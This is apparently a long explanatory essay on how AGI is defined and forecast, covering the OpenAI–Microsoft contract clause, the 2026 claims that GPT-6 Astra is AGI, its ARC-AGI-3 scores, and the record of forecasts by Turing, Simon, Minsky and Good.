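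In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also changed the consequences, so that verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to lapse in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would have kept its licence to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. The panel removed an obvious conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration at Microsoft's expense. But the experts would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" mean, with billions of dollars depending on their answer.

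On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms without an AGI clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, though The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps the licence after 2032. The Irish Times also reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its sales until 2030, up to a cap. The new terms include no panel to verify AGI and don't require OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

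| Terms | Who decides | What a declaration of AGI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's board | Exclude the AGI system from Microsoft's licence |
| Reported 2023 agreement | OpenAI, subject to a test of $100 billion in profits | The same, but only once a system could earn that much |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, and an expert panel verifies | End Microsoft's revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods, but not its licence to models and products |
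| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The clause was one of several things the companies traded, and they dropped it partly because nobody could define AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies were also negotiating because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

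At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the era of AGI", according to an opinion piece in Infobae. The remark does not change OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because under the new terms even a formal declaration of AGI would leave it unchanged. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether such a declaration was coming.

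### Microsoft's plan for superintelligence

The October 2025 agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A few weeks later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". By June 2026 Microsoft had its own frontier models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI, as Sweezy (2026) describes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

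Suleyman wants very capable systems that stay within limits and often specialise, rather than a machine with unlimited autonomy that is better than people at everything. For example, he told Reuters that he saw a path to superintelligence in medicine within two or three years. A system that diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor but could do little else would usually be called superhuman narrow AI, like a chess engine. Microsoft could therefore announce medical superintelligence on schedule without having built AGI, so Suleyman's date and other people's forecasts of superintelligence refer to different events.

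### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic assume

Google DeepMind plans with both a definition of AGI and a date, but its planning doesn't require either to be exact. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues plan for "Exceptional AGI", which is defined at the 99th-percentile level. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at the same level. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about when such a system will exist, but they find it plausible that one will by 2030.

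Someone who put the chance of Exceptional AGI by 2030 at 10% could still call it "plausible", so the word doesn't make 2030 the company's median date. Even a small chance is enough reason for the company's "anytime" approach, which favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. If Exceptional AGI arrived in 2045, the company would have neglected some slower and perhaps deeper research, but it could have used the quick measures on every system built in the meantime.

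Shah and colleagues also expect progress to be roughly continuous, without large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow. This assumption may matter more than the date, because continuous progress would let developers learn from the problems of each generation before they build the next. If one generation were far more capable than the last, developers could learn little about it from tests on the older system, and the plan would suffer even if the forecast date were right.

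Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term "AGI" because he considers it imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) instead describes "powerful AI", which he sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and work alone on tasks that take people hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

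Amodei's definition differs from most of those in use because it requires many copies of the system. A system with the skills of a Nobel laureate might count as AGI on a test of ability even if each copy needed an entire data centre, but it would be closer to one remarkable researcher than to a country of them. His definition is therefore a better guide to how much research the machines could do, which is the subject of his essay. Its disadvantage is that "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" has no standard test either.

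Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's advice sounded much more confident than the essay because it presented a similar date as likely, while Amodei had described it as an early possibility.

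Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, calls for urgent action because, he writes, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, delay is harmful because each new generation could shorten the time available to test the next. He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

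None of this requires predicting the year when powerful AI will arrive. Evaluators can start work now, and their findings are useful whether the system is two years or twenty from meeting Amodei's definition. Coordination is harder because companies must first agree on what to slow down, whether that is the computing power they use, how often they release models, or the share of research that machines do.

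### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The US government uses one of these terms differently, as a new name for AI in general. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. President Trump signed the order on 29 September. A week earlier, he had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

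Section 3 of the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and so influence a real or virtual environment. A program that recommends films fits this description, so superintelligence as the US executive branch defines it has existed for decades.

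The immediate effects are small. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that the order changes no statute, imposes no duty on private parties and contains no penalty. California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies the next day to keep writing "artificial intelligence", according to Infobae. A company that deals with both governments may have to use two names for the same program.

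The order could have larger effects later because it also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send Trump proposed legislation defining the term. Kratsios had to specify whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, a change only Congress can make. If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only the most advanced systems, some laws could stop applying to simpler programs. Mondaq expects any changes to affect the CHIPS and Science Act, among other laws, and the work on AI standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

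The order gave Kratsios little guidance for the definition, which must reflect "the capabilities described in section 1". That section is mostly praise for current systems, which it describes as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. It sets no level of performance and no group of people to compare them with. A word processor arguably amplifies human ingenuity too, so the drafters would need a threshold from somewhere else to separate frontier models from ordinary software.

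It is not publicly known whether Kratsios met the deadline. No proposed text appears to have been published, but the order only required him to submit one to the president, so the lack of a published text is not evidence that he was late. On the day of the deadline, Trump predicted that the financial regulator would soon make the new name mandatory, as Hindustan Times reports in *‘Accuracy in language’*.

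Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. The House version defines it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the House bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. To apply the first part of the definition, a court would have to decide which humans and which fields count. A narrow system that designed viruses might meet the second part without being generally intelligent.

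The same bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. For the pause, it generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. An official could use a developer's records to check whether a system meets this threshold, without judging how intelligent it is. Neither bill has become law.

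### Which plans need a date or a definition

Few of these plans depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. OpenAI's promise to step aside did, because its typical condition was a probability that another project would build AGI within two years. It also required a definition of AGI. Google DeepMind's plan requires only a realistic chance that AGI will arrive early. A ten-year error in the median forecast could have led OpenAI to stop competing far too soon, but it would do little harm to a programme of precautions that take few resources.

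Other plans need a definition of AGI but not a date. Microsoft's rights under the earlier contracts would have changed on the day OpenAI reached AGI, whether that was in 2027 or 2050. The proposed ban on superintelligence also depends on a definition rather than a date. A vague definition is a serious problem in these cases, because someone gains or loses a great deal depending on whether a system that may be borderline qualifies. Shah and colleagues can use a looser definition, because they can start testing a system without knowing exactly when it becomes Exceptional AGI.

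The remaining plans need neither. Microsoft's present licence ends on a calendar date. The research intern goal depends on a kind of task, and the pause in the House bill depends on computing power. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* that Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Under it, the companies are to have internal control teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the board committees that oversee them are to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It can write that report without deciding whether any system is superintelligent.

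Plans of this kind are easier to carry out, but what they measure may become a poor guide to what people care about. If developers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a model as capable as one just above the bill's threshold could fall well below it. The bill partly allows for this by having the head of the new department adjust the figure every year. That official would need some idea of which capabilities the threshold was meant to cover.

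## The view that AGI has already arrived

Some researchers and executives think AGI already exists, which would leave nothing to forecast. They disagree on when it arrived. Some point to the language models of 2023, others to those of early 2026 or to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

### The argument from generality

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train a language model only to predict the next word, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this task is special because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a program can better predict the end of "She dropped the ice cube into the hot soup and it" if it has learned that ice melts. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete"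 task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

People who lose language through brain damage may still be capable of general thinking, such as doing mathematics, playing chess or composing music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and general thinking are not so cleanly separated in language models, and that these models can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

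His argument supports a claim about the breadth of the models' abilities, but it offers little evidence of how well they did each task. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models as only "Emerging AGI". Another group of researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Aguilera Briones notes that people largely agreed about what that model did, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

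Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a fuller case in the journal *Nature* in 2026. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they define general intelligence as strong performance in many domains, including mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They argue that it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, since people have general intelligence and no person is perfect or can do everything. They also argue that it doesn't require a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability.

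Chen and his colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- basic literacy and adequate conversation
- gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because few people reach it. In a March 2025 experiment on conversation at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual people to be human. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

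This argument is appealing because it holds machines and people to the same standard. An employer who interviews an applicant for an hour doesn't doubt that she has general intelligence, although he has tested very few of her abilities. But inferring untested abilities from a few tested ones is safer with a person than with a machine, because human abilities tend to occur together. A person who solves PhD-level problems can almost certainly remember yesterday's meeting, whereas GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

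### Replies to the academic case

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar data. The Turing test is also easy to game. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it with conversational tricks that fooled non-expert judges.

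They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often gave the same ratings as people, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the models stayed confident while people often withheld judgment. The experiment is stronger evidence than the Goostman case because it shows a difference that could cause errors in new situations, where unsupported confidence is most dangerous.

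Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes a different objection. He argues that nobody can fully explain human thought, but engineers know that language models work by statistical prediction, which explains their behaviour without any need to infer intelligence. This argument makes intelligence depend on our not knowing how it works, yet people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Bergen also disputes the premise that engineers know how the models work, because researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

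The essay *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which can differ a great deal. One can accept that a chatbot has the flexible competence of an ordinary person but deny that it is the system OpenAI's charter describes or the one Amodei expects to speed up science.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI" in March 2026 (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how long it would take AI to build a billion-dollar company (Noqta, *Jensen Huang Declares 'We Have Achieved AGI,' Sparking Fierce Industry Debate*, 2026). Building one would be a remarkable achievement, but it wouldn't show that a system could do most other kinds of work.

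At the briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

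Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. In the same post he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Brockman shared the post and said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

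The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he predicted that one of three successive models would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This forecast is about what people will believe, so it could come true because they lower their thresholds.

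OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips, so both companies would gain if customers believed the claim. That doesn't make the claim false, but without a test it adds nothing to the published results. Investors also seem to have been unmoved, since *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) tries to explain why the market didn't care. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

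### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that the AI system being tested has never seen, with no instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The system must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of the games.

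ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two harnesses in which the foundation ran Astra. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model write notes and choose which to carry forward through the game, but the model loses the rest of its reasoning. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

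ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. For Astra, therefore, keeping earlier reasoning mattered much more than the amount of reasoning.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of the announcement gave the score as 98.6%. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blame OpenAI's changing figures on "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. For ARC-AGI-3, though, OpenAI may simply have switched reasoning settings, since ARC Prize's own results with the adapter are 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at a lower one. Choosing the best of six results still makes the model look better, but here by only about one point.

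The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter score is closer to what Astra can do in practice. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra still falls short by that measure. But the people in the experiment didn't have to forget their reasoning between moves, so the adapter score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs.

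With the adapter, Astra also needed less trial and error than people, using fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's sceptical prediction that people would remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Running a school involves conflicting goals, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. An AGI should be able to solve the games, but so might a system that could not run a school. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably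 means there will never be a single test.

### What nobody has tested

There is no single test for AGI, but one can compare Astra with the many tests researchers have proposed, as the AGI Society did on 10 September. The table sorts the main tests by the kind of evidence available for Astra.

| Proposed test | What a system must do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | From earlier GPT models |
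| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Tested: 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Computer and office benchmarks | Operate software and complete office tasks | Tested: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | Marcus's estimate: one or two |
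| Levels of AGI | Match skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | No agreed benchmark |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | No direct test, though office benchmarks cover a small part |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | No direct test |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes and earn a degree | No direct test |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve any problem that a tester can build from the objects in a room | No direct test |

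None of these clearly shows that Astra took a test and failed it. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench would worry a company that wanted to hand over its workflows, but nobody has set a pass mark for AGI on that benchmark. Marcus's estimate comes closest to a failing grade, though it doesn't separate the remaining eight or nine tasks into those Astra can't do and those nobody has tried it on.

The evidence from earlier models is also indirect, because a new model can be worse than the old one at some tasks. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The AGI Society also warns about results from other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about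 the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

A system may or may not have an ability that hasn't been tested. These gaps in testing are a bigger problem for Brockman and Huang than for their critics, because anyone who claims that a system is general needs evidence of a wide range of abilities, while a critic only has to show that the system lacks one important ability.

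### Efficiency, creativity and learning

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems need too much of everything. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet learn and reason better. Chen and his colleagues reply that general intelligence may produce efficiency but doesn't include it by definition. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 also partly answers Bach, but it covers only what the model did during the game, and the model's training was OpenAI's largest ever. If intelligence is the efficiency of learning, as Chollet defines it, a fair comparison should also count that training.

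Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Most people would fail this standard too, since few of them could do anything that Goertzel couldn't. His objection is more persuasive against claims of superintelligence, or of Amodei's "country of geniuses", than against the claim that a system has reached the level of an ordinary adult.

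Musser says current models are also weak at learning. Astra can learn the rules of a game and write them down, but notes about one game do not change the model. A new employee who had to reread a file every morning to know what she had learned the day before might do well for a week, but after five years the file would be enormous. Chen and his colleagues complain that industry leaders ask for instant learning, which no person can do. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer this objection, because people do learn slowly and keep what they learn.

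### Uneven ability and unreliability

Walsh told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis's combined index put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind models from Anthropic and Meta, whereas in OpenAI's own results on specialised tests it did 10% to 20% better than its predecessor and its main competitors. The ranking depends on the choice of tests, which is a reason not to judge whether AGI has arrived by any one index.

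The usual reply is that people are uneven too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that we see machines as uneven only because we have made ourselves the standard. That is right, but there is a practical reason to use the human standard. People designed offices, schools and laws around human strengths and weaknesses, so a machine with different weaknesses causes trouble where nobody has prepared for it.

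Reliability matters most when nobody is checking the work. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra's rate of hallucination, or made-up information, was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor. On Artificial Analysis's test, the rate fell from 92% to 51%. The two tests measure different things, but the new model still makes things up on both. Chen and his colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases, yet we still call them intelligent. They also say that autonomy is not part of intelligence.

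If they are right, an unreliable system can still be generally intelligent, but its unreliability counts against it under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Unreliability also matters to employers, who would have to pay people to check the work. According to Live Science, OpenAI has abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

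### Who is moving the standard

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising their standards each time AI succeeds. Scientific American attributes the idea to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. Chess seemed to require thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test received little news coverage.

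Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the charge against Marcus in particular. Forrester points out that he helped develop the definition based on human psychology but judged Astra by the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus had published those tasks before Astra, so he did not invent them in response to it, but a critic with several standards can still choose whichever one the latest model fails.

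Making the tests for AGI stricter can also be a reasonable response to evidence. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. It was fair to want a stricter test after that discovery. Rejecting every test as soon as a machine passes it, without explaining what the test failed to measure, would be unfair.

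The opposite charge is that companies weaken the definition of AGI so that they can claim success. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people, often with commercial incentives, now use it to mean good benchmark scores or useful work. They are only partly right about the history, because although Goertzel and Pennachin stressed learning, Gubrud's earlier definition was already about taking over human work. Their charge fits the claims of 2026 better. Brockman could have applied the standard in his company's charter, but he did not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

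Both charges can be true, since they concern different people. Readers can check them against what each person wrote before the result came in. ARC Prize does well because it said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Huang does badly because he gave no definition that anyone could hold him to.

### What this does to forecasts

Suppose that in 2020 Anna gave an 80% chance of AGI by the end of September 2026 and Ben gave 10%. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If AGI has arrived, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it has not, she scores 0.64 and he scores 0.01. Agüera y Arcas would say that Anna was the better forecaster and Marcus would say Ben was, although neither disputes any of Astra's scores.

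The same problem arises when judging forecasters as a group. A historian could make past forecasters look over-optimistic by holding them all to the definition in OpenAI's charter, or prescient by accepting the 2023 models as AGI. A fair judgment would use the definition each forecaster had in mind, but many never stated one.

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by predicting a test result instead of AGI, but they have to describe the test in detail. For example, the forecast "Some model will score above 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026" doesn't specify the harness. Astra met that forecast with the provider adapter but fell more than 30 points short with the standard harness.

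## What was predicted from 1950 to 2012, and how it turned out

Early forecasters seldom described a test in detail, but most of their predictions are still easy to judge. They mostly predicted dates between 1967 and 2004, and even people who think AGI already exists say it arrived no earlier than the language models of 2023. Predictions for those years were therefore too early, whether or not AGI exists now.

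It is harder to establish what the forecasters said, because quotations tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied old predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and read many of them in the original. He thinks excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The best-known predictions come from around that time:

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Date | Result |
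|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machines have a 30% pass rate in the Turing test | 2000 | Clearly exceeded by 2025 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science takes off | 1978 | Wrong |
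| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Few kinds of intellectual work remain beyond machines | "Within a generation" | Wrong, if a generation is 20 to 30 years |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far surpasses the cleverest person | About 1994, give or take ten years | Wrong |

### Turing and Simon

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) give Turing's estimate as a 30% pass rate by 2000. Elsewhere they shorten it to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which suggests a machine that nobody can tell from a person. Turing's standard was much lower, since a program could meet it without fooling most judges. GPT-4.5 achieved a 73% pass rate in the San Diego experiment of 2025, more than twice the rate he predicted. If no earlier program counts as having met his standard, Turing was about 25 years too early.

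Simon and Newell wrote their 1957 talk together, and Simon delivered it. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
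- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Only the chess prediction has a clear result. Deep Blue won in 1997, so the feat took forty years instead of ten. Whether the other predictions came true depends on what counts as "important", "considerable" and "most". Simon told the same audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found it aesthetically interesting, so a generous critic could have called the music prediction nearly true when Simon made it.

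None of the four is a forecast of human-level AI. Simon did say that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he did not name a year. Muehlhauser finds the phrase unclear, though the other predictions suggest Simon was thinking of a few decades. Simon also warned that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. His examples included one that learned to tell the letters A and O apart and another that proved theorems.

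The chess forecast mattered more at the time than it would now. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. If so, a computer chess champion in 1967 would have been a large step towards general intelligence. This assumption was more wrong than the date, because Deep Blue did beat the world champion in 1997, but without general intelligence.

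In 1960 Simon predicted, in a line people still quote, that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same text, he expected firms to divide jobs between people and machines by comparative advantage, so that people would keep the tasks they do best relative to machines.

For example, suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or unpack 12 crates an hour, while a worker can process 10 invoices or unpack 6 crates. The machine is ten times as fast with invoices but only twice as fast with crates, so a firm with few machines would use them for invoices and pay people to unpack crates. Simon thought people would keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, dealing with others face to face, or some kinds of unusual problem solving.

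Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by cost as well as ability. He is right that the full passage does not forecast mass unemployment, or machines cheap enough to replace everyone. But comparative advantage only explains why people would still have work if machines could do all of it. It does not weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, and machines in 1980 fell far short of that claim.

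### Minsky and Good

Minsky's documented forecasts became more confident over time. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He didn't say how long a generation was, but if it was 30 years, the deadline was 1997. By then a computer had just mastered chess, and no program could hold an ordinary conversation.

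The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published several forecasts, so we can trace how he changed his mind. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if someone built such a machine within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

By 1962 his estimate was 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, he thought, people could then build one equal to a human baby, and for slightly more, one equal to the baby Newton. They could educate that machine and have it design a better one. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten.

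*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good used "ultraintelligent" to mean far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

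Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his predicted date back by 16 years, so the machine went from being 16 years away to 24. A forecaster who finds a problem harder than expected should revise in this direction, but Good didn't go far enough. He deserves some credit for stating his uncertainty, which Simon and Minsky mostly did not, though his ranges were still much too narrow.

### The "three to eight years" quotation

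The most extreme prediction of the period may be a fabricated quotation. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

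Minsky denied having said this. He objected as soon as he saw the article, years before the forecast could have failed. Two histories of AI report that he wrote a rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

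Darrach was also careless with checkable facts. He misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although according to one of the histories it could barely get down a straight corridor.

None of this proves what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, and it doesn't fit well with what he wrote in 1967. Minsky's own published forecast, "within a generation", was also over-optimistic, so critics of early AI can cite that instead of the magazine's version.

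### What other researchers expected

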